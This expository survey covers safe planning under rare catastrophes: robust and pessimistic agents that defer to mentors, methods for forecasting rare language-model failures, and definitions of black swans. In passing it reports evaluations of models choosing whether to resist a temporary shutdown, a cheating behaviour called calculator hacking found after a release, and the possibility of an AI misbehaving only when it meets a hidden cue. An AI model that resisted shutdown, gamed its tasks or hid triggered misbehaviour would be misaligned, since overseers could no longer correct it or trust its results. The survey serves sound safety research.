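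Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe *likelihood sets*, which use the KL divergence in the opposite direction and also restore the possibility of ruin. A likelihood set contains every model under which the observed data is not too improbable. Suppose the company has skipped 100 inspections without a ruin, and the cut-off is 5%. A machine with a 2.95% chance of ruin per skip would survive 100 skips 5% of the time, so the set includes every chance of ruin up to 2.95%. The worst-case value of skipping is then −29.5. The set shrinks as the company skips more inspections without a ruin, and after about 3,000 skips the planner starts to skip as well.

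That is reasonable if the log is complete, but if it leaves out ruined machines, the set shrinks in the same way and the planner is wrong. If nobody has listed "ruined" as a state, no measure of distance helps, because all the models in U share the same list of states.

A larger set does not always make a planner more careful, either. Suppose the set allows an extra 1% chance of ruin after every action, including inspecting, since a clumsy inspector could break the machine. The worst case is now −10 for skipping and −11 for inspecting, so the planner skips. The set has to be narrower for the action the company knows better. A likelihood set is narrower for inspecting if the company has 3,000 clean inspections on record and only 100 clean skips. The worst cases are then about −2 for inspecting and −29.5 for skipping, so the planner inspects.

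### What caution gives up

The other standard objection is that a large set makes the planner too cautious. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that small sets may exclude the true outcome, while large ones often lead to overly pessimistic decisions. If the machine's true chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000, skipping the inspection is worth −0.1, and a planner that always inspects loses 0.9 every time. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) offers a way to estimate how much performance a designer gives up by enlarging the set to miss fewer outcomes.

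Too much pessimism can lose an agent much of the available reward. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) studies planners that learn from a fixed set of records. Most such planners are deliberately pessimistic about actions the records don't cover. In a simple test, an agent had 100 pulls on a slot machine with two arms. The records covered only one arm, which paid out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent never tried the other arm. If that arm always paid, the agent would collect about 50 payouts instead of nearly 100.

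Ni and colleagues compared this with an agent that averages over the possible models. The averaging agent tries the unknown arm briefly and then stays with the better one, so it loses only a little when the unknown arm is worse. They then built a full-scale version and tested it on 33 standard datasets. It was about as good as the leading pessimistic methods overall and set new records on seven of the datasets. On the realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data.

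This is good evidence against pessimism as a general rule, but a bad pull on a slot machine loses at most one payout, and the agent can pull again. It couldn't try again if a mistake ruined the machine.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object that earlier work on robust MDPs assumes the planner already knows the transition probabilities approximately, and equally well everywhere. That knowledge would require somebody to have already observed every failure that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

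Their agent does not need a fixed list of states. Each of its world-models is a rule that predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The class of models can be infinite, and the world can change or never repeat itself. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability, or *weight*, of every world-model by Bayes' rule, so that models which predicted well gain weight. The weights always add up to 1.
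2. It takes the models in order of weight, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a chosen number β, such as 0.95.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst case among those models.
4. It decides whether to follow that policy or let a *mentor* choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

For the last step, deciding whether to defer to the mentor, the agent also keeps a weighted set of models of the mentor. It samples one world-model and one mentor-model according to their weights and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible because all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

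The agent therefore usually asks for help because the mentor might do better, not because it has detected a danger. Its protection comes from worst-case planning. It needs the mentor because its pessimism makes it avoid anything new, so it would otherwise learn very little.

### The inspection example with β = 0.95

Suppose the agent has two world-models, one without ruin and one in which skipping leads to ruin 1% of the time. The table compares the pessimistic agent acting without the mentor to an ordinary planner that takes a weighted average of the two models' scores.

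| Weight of the model with ruin | Loss from ruin | Does the agent keep that model? | Pessimistic agent | Averaging planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,000 | yes | inspects | tie |
| 0.04 | 1,000 | no | skips | skips |
| 0.04 | 100,000 | no | skips | inspects |
| no such model | 1,000 | – | skips | skips |

In the top row, the model without ruin has a weight of 0.90, which is below 0.95, so the agent adds the other model. The worst case for skipping becomes −10, so the agent inspects. When the model with ruin has a weight of 0.04, the model without ruin passes 0.95 by itself. The agent then leaves out the model with ruin and skips, with a robustness gap of 9.

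The third row shows a weakness of the cut-off, which depends only on how probable a model is, not on how much is at stake. With a loss of 100,000, the averaging planner scores skipping at −40 and inspects. The pessimistic agent has discarded the model with ruin, so it skips. An agent that assumes the worst can therefore be less careful than one that takes an average. Raising β to 0.97 would fix this case, but the problem would return with a model that has a weight of 0.02 and an even larger loss.

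If no model contains ruin, pessimism changes nothing. The worst of several models that all leave out ruin is still a model without ruin.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that the agent's probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They assume that the true world is one of the agent's world-models and that the mentor's real policy is one of its mentor-models.

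The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0.5. The agent eventually picks the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Neither result gives a time limit, though, so the agent might need the mentor for a very long time.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event in a broad class, setting β high enough makes the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause it arbitrarily small. The event will probably never happen unless the mentor causes it. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even know that it is possible.

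The proof uses a copy of the true world that is identical until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then, the copy predicts exactly as well as the truth, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the copy, any policy that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses a different policy or, if every policy has a worst case of zero, asks the mentor.

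The theorem also gives a number:

chance that the agent is the first to cause the event ≤ (1 − β) / (starting weight of the altered copy)

If the copy starts with a weight of one in a million, β = 0.95 gives an upper limit of 50,000, which guarantees nothing. To lower the limit to 1%, β has to be 0.99999999. Such small weights are hard to avoid because infinitely many models share a total weight of 1.

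Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while before the agent takes over. The evidence from that period could greatly raise the true model's weight. This helps, but the altered copy's weight rises only in proportion to the true model's. If the copy starts with a thousandth of the true model's weight, it keeps that ratio until the event happens, so its weight cannot exceed about 0.001 before then. A 1% limit would then need β = 0.99999.

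The ratio also differs from event to event, which makes β hard to choose. The theorem guarantees a suitable β for each event, but designers would have to pick one value without knowing which event to worry about. Setting β extremely close to 1 doesn't solve this, because almost any action is unprecedented under some description, such as skipping an inspection on the third rainy Tuesday of the year. The closer β is to 1, the more of these harmless novelties the agent treats as possible disasters, and the longer it will probably depend on the mentor.

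### Too large to compute

The assumption that the true world is among the agent's models is easiest to accept if the class of models is enormous. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class that covers essentially every world a computer could simulate. But no computer could update the weights of all those models, let alone find the policy with the best worst case across them. Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is practical only with a very simple class, which is much more likely to leave out the possibility of ruin.

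They answer that avoiding unknown failures is hard even for an agent with unlimited computing power, so a theoretical solution is worth having. They also expect that better ways to approximate Bayesian reasoning in general would make it possible to approximate their agent. It is unclear how much of the safety result would hold for an approximate agent, because a method that ignores improbable models to reduce computation could discard the altered copies that the proof depends on.

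*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), a related proposal with the same difficulty, describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimisation risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best of its mentors shrinks to zero over time, and that the agent, when acting for itself, doesn't trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. The paper doesn't provide a version that a computer could run, and leaves that for future work.

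### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe an agent that asks for help when its situation is too different from any in which it has already had advice. The agent does not use a weighted class of worlds.

They first consider an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. At each step, its action gives it some chance of getting through safely, and its chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these. They compare it with the mentor by

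regret = E[log(product of the mentor's chances) − log(product of the agent's chances)]

Multiplying the chances of surviving each step suits permanent losses because small risks compound. If the mentor has a 99.99% chance of surviving each step and the agent has a 99.9% chance, the mentor has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and the agent only 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret per step, to shrink towards zero as the planned number of steps grows.

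Without some further assumption, no agent could meet this standard. If one of two untried doors leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery, nothing tells the agent which to open. A mentor can tell it, but an agent in a complicated world almost never sees exactly the same situation twice, so advice has to transfer from one situation to another. The paper assumes that it does:

|chance of safety with the right advice − chance of safety with advice from another state| ≤ L × distance between the two states

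For example, let the state be a machine's temperature and let L be 0.001 per degree. Suppose the mentor said at 60 degrees that skipping the inspection was fine. An agent that relies on that answer at 62 degrees gives up at most 0.2 percentage points of safety compared with asking again. At 90 degrees, it could give up as much as 3 percentage points.

The algorithm follows from this assumption. An ordinary learning program predicts what the mentor would do. The agent looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action. If that state is close enough, the agent acts on the prediction. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor says. The agent also asks for help at a few random times, which keeps the predictions accurate.

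Plaut and colleagues prove that the total regret for catastrophe over T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The number of requests for help grows at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T, so the agent asks less and less often.

The same algorithm also earns an average reward per step whose shortfall from the mentor's goes to zero. The agent never observes rewards, so its safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that fits the similarity assumption. One can therefore define a small catastrophe as any move into a state that the mentor would have been less likely to reach. An agent that avoids all of these ends up in states about as good as the mentor's.

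This test is stricter than the performance test that Cohen and Hutter's agent passes. Their test compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. If the agent has already ruined the machine, the mentor can do no better from there, so the agent still passes. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor separately from the same initial position, so a ruined machine counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

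The number of requests is the main practical difficulty. The table shows what the formula gives if one ignores its constant factors:

| Dimensions of the state | Requests in a million steps | Steps until only 1% are requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 | 100 million |
| 10 | about 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | about 930,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are upper limits, and an agent that stays in a small part of its world could ask for help far less often. But a realistic description of a factory or a street has many more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the limits grow almost as fast as T when n is large, and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent past data at the start, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space one question at a time.

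Both mentor schemes also assume that someone is free to reply immediately, but Waymo's remote staff could not reply that quickly during the San Francisco blackout.

### Mentors who miss the danger

Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who watches an agent and steps in when needed may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. They argue that their own agent needs less from its mentor, who only has to avoid causing the disaster. For example, if a foreman has inspected every machine for 30 years out of habit, skipping an inspection would be unprecedented. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to skip one, even if nobody remembers why the inspections matter.

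A mentor who skips inspections removes that protection. In the theorem, an event depends only on the history and the agent's next action. Skipping an inspection is such an event, but ruin is not, because chance decides whether it follows. Once the mentor has skipped an inspection, skipping has a precedent, and the agent's caution depends on whether it still keeps a model in which ruin can follow.

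Suppose that model is true and starts with a weight of 0.1. Each time the mentor skips without harm, the model's weight falls. After 75 harmless skips, it drops below 0.05, and an agent with β = 0.95 discards the model. The chance of 75 harmless skips is 47%. In the other 53% of cases, the mentor ruins the machine first, and the agent learns of the danger from that. The inequality behind the theorem puts the chance of discarding the true model at no more than 50%, which is close to the actual 47%.

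Plaut and colleagues also allow the mentor to be mistaken, but they measure regret only against what the mentor would have done. If the mentor always skips and the agent learns to do the same, the regret is zero, even though each has a 63% chance of ruining the machine within 100 steps.

Even a well-informed mentor can't help if the agent doesn't ask. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, describe a self-driving car near a volcano. Its sensors can't distinguish lava from rocks. A car with Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would treat the two alike, as the cautious robot in Lavaland would, so it would apply the mentor's advice about rocks to the lava without asking.

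Plaut and colleagues accept that measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. They would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their present model does not cover this. The machine would have to treat a burnt-out bearing as evidence about catastrophe, which requires some idea of how the two are connected.

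## Forecasting rare failures of language models

Near misses are easier to measure in language models than in physical machines. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so researchers can work out how likely a harmful reply was even when the actual reply was harmless. Since 2024, several groups have used these probabilities to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test of practical size.

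### What a clean record rules out

If a failure has probability p in each independent test, the waiting-time formula gives a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ that it does not appear in n tests. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The same calculation gave the upper limit of 2.95% in the likelihood set for 100 skipped inspections.

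Kalra and Paddock of RAND considered in 2016 whether test driving could prove a self-driving car safe. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher. Strictly speaking, the company has to restart the count whenever it changes the software.

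Estimating a rare failure rate takes even more tests than putting an upper bound on it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million samples. Tests with fewer samples can miss real differences between models. Even among models with more than 99.9% accuracy, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. When the true failure probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, plain sampling gives almost no information about it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that the observed rate is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

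### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The 3/n rule applies to a failure that somebody has already named. Testers may also want to know how much they have never seen in any form. The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds of outcome that are absent from a sample. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds that appear exactly once / number of observations

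Suppose that testers sort 500 errors by a software agent into kinds (the counts are invented):

| Kind of error | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrong file path | 310 |
| Misread error message | 140 |
| Same command run twice | 41 |
| Temporary file deleted | 4 |
| Five other kinds, one error each | 5 |

The estimated missing mass is 5/500, so the next error has about a 1% chance of being a kind the testers have never seen. This is because an error taken out of the sample would be new to someone who had seen the other 499 only if it were the sole error of its kind, which is true of five errors in 500. The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort errors, and it would be much higher if they counted every wrong file path as its own kind.

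The missing-mass estimate is close to right on average, but it can be badly wrong about a single danger. A log of 100 skipped inspections without a ruin contains only one kind of outcome, "still working", 100 times. No kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although ruin still has a 1% chance. If the log contains exactly one ruin, the estimate is 1%, although no kind of outcome remains unseen. For the log without a ruin, the 3/n rule gives a more useful answer, an upper limit of 3%.

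Missing mass also does not measure severity. If unseen kinds make up 1% of an agent's errors, they could be misspelt names or deleted databases. They add 0.01 to the expected loss from the next error if their average loss is 1, and 1,000 if it is 100,000.

### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/n rule uses only the fact that no failure occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a finer measurement, the probability that a given test query leads the model to show an unwanted behaviour. They call this the query's *elicitation probability*. A dangerous request that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is one in 10,000.

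Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest level that n users' queries will reach. A developer with 1,000 test queries can measure Q(100) fairly well and Q(1,000) roughly, but needs a forecast for Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, make it as follows:

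1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, and extend it to a share of 1/n. The forecast score is then −(log n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a much shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores. They don't prove that this type applies, but they support the choice with its fit to their data and an analogy to how language models improve with more training.

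On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of Q by the same factor. Suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast keeps shrinking it by a third:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
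| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and read one reply to each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

The same line also yields forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one bad reply if every query gets a single reply. That chance can be high even when no query is especially dangerous, because small probabilities add up across many queries.

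### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract a key piece of information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In a second experiment, on misaligned actions, Claude answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist a temporary shutdown, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions.

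For comparison, a simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so that an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
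| Misuse: chance of at least one bad reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line's error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is large but smaller than the bell curve's error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. The line's forecast of the highest misuse probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence, and the line's was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

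The errors for misaligned actions were small partly because some of the test instructions had already produced the bad answer more than half the time, which made the task easier. In tests without such instructions, the errors were 0.19 for the line method and 0.28 for the bell-curve method. The two methods did about equally well when the experimenters combined the answers to ten questions into one measure.

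Most of the misuse tests defined the elicitation probability as the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses replies that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. Its forecasts had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest. When that maximum rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% later, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

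These experiments extended the line by a factor of 1,000 at most. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and then serves a billion would have to extend it by a factor of a million. Nobody has checked a forecast over that range, because that would require testing about a billion queries.

### When the tests lack a kind of query

The forecast assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Even then, a small test can miss a rare and dangerous kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built such a case in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, where an agent must cross a grid while avoiding traps. Only 0.15% of their grids had many traps. A test on 96 grids has an 87% chance of including none of these, while 1,920 later grids contain about three on average. When the test includes none, the forecast reflects only the agent's performance on the other grids, so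 it is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum found the same error with real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. By contrast, Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were more often too high, perhaps partly because a single model wrote all the queries on each topic from the same instructions, which probably made them more alike than real users' queries.

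Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits it. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 in the grid world and by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret. But a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When they trained without a safeguard in the password game, the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks changes that would raise a risk score. The training data must include the rare kind of input, however, so the method does not protect against a kind that nobody has thought of.

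Small changes in wording can matter as much as a new kind of query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. The test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups.

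The choice of prompts affects even simple measurements. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model responds to a random string of 40 word fragments with at least 20,000 fragments. One Nvidia model did so 54.5% of the time when the prompts were built from its own vocabulary, and 0.9% of the time when they were built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues conclude that such a probability depends on both the model and the prompts, and warn against treating it as a rate for ordinary use.

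### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of a fixed sentence because sampling whole replies takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with *importance sampling*, which draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version gives the same reply once in ten. A sample of 500 from the unsafe version contains about 50 such replies. Each is given a weight of 0.001 because the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce it. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing even one harmful reply is about 5%.

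Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Without the shift, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random tries.

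The correction also distinguishes importance sampling from a plain search for bad inputs. Such a search can find failures, as the adversary that beat KataGo did, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, produce the unsafe version by adjusting the model's weights, so they need no starting examples of the failure. On two small models, they estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. The events that were easiest to check involved particular words appearing. For the rarest of these, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. They also tried the approach of Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which changes sampled texts step by step to raise a score. With it, they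 found no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

Wu and Hilton also looked for a method that works without finding any failures. They worked with very small language models and tried to estimate how often a given word would be the model's top choice, for words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method they tested could run the model 65,536 times. To get the correct answers, they ran the model on over four billion random inputs.

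Just before a language model chooses a word, it computes a list of numbers called *activations*. The lists have 512 numbers in the models Wu and Hilton studied. One of their methods splits each list into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. Pairing every first part with every second part from 65,536 runs gives over four billion artificial lists. The method estimates the probability of a rare word as the share of these lists that would produce it. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both were more accurate than plain sampling.

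Wu and Hilton still see a reason to prefer methods based on activations, which could in principle reveal the risk of a failure without finding an input that triggers it. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. An AI system might similarly behave well until it meets a cue that no search would find.

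The recombining method is valid only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the recombining method overestimated the rarest probabilities on the same benchmark, while importance sampling often returned zero. Their own method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps, so that an event with a probability of one in a million becomes, for example, six steps with a probability of one in ten each. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the rare word and generates new ones near them.

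This was often the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombining method did better because it tended to overestimate. For a ruinous event, zero is the worst possible underestimate, since the same belief led the planner to skip the inspection.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights by tracking the distribution of activations from layer to layer. Its guarantee covers networks with random weights, and Parulekar and Liu note that trained language models are outside its scope.

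### A forecast checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of this general kind with a model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the simulated replies and, after the release, in real ones.

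Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was that the simulated environment did not reproduce the model's tools faithfully. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A forecast can therefore fail even with realistic queries if the rest of the test differs from real use.

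Overall, the simulation did about as well as a forecast that nothing would change from the previous model, but it beat that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur also requires someone to have identified it first. Williams and colleagues partly address this by having an automated auditor search the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found that this search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But the auditor can only find behaviour that occurs in the simulated replies and that it classifies as bad.

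### From a probability to a robustness gap

Calculating a robustness gap from a failure's probability also requires the loss the failure causes and a comparison of the available policies. Suppose that one query in a million gets a harmful reply that causes a loss of 1,000, and that a filter costing 0.0001 per query would prevent it. Without the filter, the expected loss is 0.001 per query, so the best policy is to use it. Leaving it out gives a gap of 0.0009 per query, or 900,000 over a billion queries. If the same reply caused a loss of only 10, the filter would cost more than it saved, and leaving it out would give a gap of zero.

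In this example, the harm from a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 50 depends on the direction of the error. If the forecast is 50 times too low, the expected loss appears to be 0.00002 per query, so the developer leaves out the filter and incurs the whole gap. A forecast that is 50 times too high does no harm, because the developer buys the filter, which is the right choice anyway. If the reply caused a loss of only 10, the high forecast would lead to a needless purchase, with a much smaller gap of 0.00009 per query.

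The damage also has to be estimated with a model, and as with Jin and Lee's comparator, a model that leaves it out will not reveal the gap.

### Tolerating individual failures

Because tests cannot exclude every rare failure, *Safety Cases* favours arrangements in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Such arrangements can reduce the evidence a developer needs. Under the 3/n rule, three billion tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in a billion. If a catastrophe requires three independent safeguards to fail at once, each safeguard needs a failure rate of only one in 1,000, which 3,000 tests without a failure would support.

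That saving shrinks if some queries get past all three safeguards for the same reason. Suppose one dangerous query in a million does so. The combined failure rate is then about one in a million, 1,000 times higher than calculated. Testing each safeguard 3,000 times would almost certainly not reveal the problem. To rule out a failure rate that high, the developer would have to test the three together about three million times.

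The same reasoning applies to many copies of one system. If 1,000 copies each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The chance that ten or more do is about one in ten million. But copies of a language model have identical weights, so a prompt that makes one misbehave will probably affect the others. If that prompt spreads, they could all fail together, much as hundreds of Waymo cars stopped for the same reason.

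A company also has to be able to survive any single failure, so it needs backups that the same failure cannot destroy, which PocketOS did not have. If it can survive each failure, the company can use a forecast to decide how many failures its staff and backups must be able to handle. If the forecast is 20 failures a day but could be 50 times too low, the company should prepare for 1,000 a day.

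## Do formal definitions capture Taleb's black swan?

Taleb used the term "black swan" for events that the people concerned had no reason to expect. Many Europeans thought black swans did not exist until Dutch sailors found some in Australia in 1697. AI researchers often use the term more loosely. For example, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) discusses oddly placed stop signs, the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 under the single heading of black swans and tail risks.

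### Taleb's criteria and the observer

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb defines a black swan as an event with three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme effect, which can be good or bad. After it happens, people explain it in a way that makes it look predictable. Taleb's examples include the First World War and the rise of the internet.

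Whether an event lies outside expectations depends on the observer. Taleb's example is a turkey and its butcher. Suppose the turkey has eaten safely for 1,000 days. It could use the 3/n rule to put its daily risk of slaughter at no more than 0.3%, while the butcher already knows the date. The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were likewise a black swan for most people but not for the men who planned them. Taleb therefore warned against a definition that is "invariant in the eyes of all observers", as Barth and Schreft (2025) report in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*.

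Barth and Schreft, two economists who study financial crises, try to remove this dependence. They define a black swan as a high-impact event that was inconceivable before it happened, but they allow that some individual may have thought of it if the event overturns the common view of what is possible. Their definition replaces one observer with a community, which can also be ignorant of things that some of its members know. Their examples include the September 11 attacks and the atomic bomb, both of which people had planned.

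They also object that Taleb's events cannot be both rare and unpredictable, because calling an event rare assumes that somebody knows its probability. Distinguishing the true model from the perceived model resolves this objection. In the inspection example, ruin is rare in the true model, with a probability of 1%, but impossible in the perceived one.

### Why Taleb denied that Covid-19 qualified

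Taleb called Covid-19 a "white swan", an event with a large effect that was certain to happen sooner or later. The historical record supports this. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about four in a century. At that rate, or 4% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic in 25 years is 64%. Anyone could have made that estimate in 2019 without knowing which virus would cause the next pandemic or when it would begin.

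Vermeulen (2025), in *The black swan paradox*, points out the irony that Taleb called the Covid-19 pandemic "wholly predictable", when his own third criterion says that people describe black swans this way afterwards. This is a good reason to distrust verdicts given after an event. But earlier pandemics were on record before Covid-19, so the case for calling it a white swan does not depend on hindsight.

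Vermeulen also asks whether "the event" means the outbreak or its global consequences, and this objection is harder to answer. A government could have planned for a pandemic but not for closing its schools and borders for months. Its model would then include the event at one level of detail and omit it at another.

Barth and Schreft classify Covid-19 as a black swan. Their checklist for classifying past events covers government intervention, news coverage, international coordination, changes in industry and interest in new laws. These measure how strongly people reacted, which is poor evidence of whether they had foreseen the event.

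### Events that an observer cannot imagine

Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, define a black swan as an event that a given observer cannot imagine, leaving out hindsight because they consider it inessential. "Imagining" an event means being able to work out a response to it. A planner that lists ruin with probability zero can imagine ruin in this sense, because it can still calculate what to do about a ruined machine, but a planner with no entry for ruin can't.

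They then try to prove that unimaginable events must occur, using two assumptions:

1. At least one event that occurs is so bad that the observer cannot imagine anything worse.
2. For every event that occurs, a worse one also occurs.

By the second assumption, something worse than the event in the first assumption occurs. By the first, the observer cannot imagine it.

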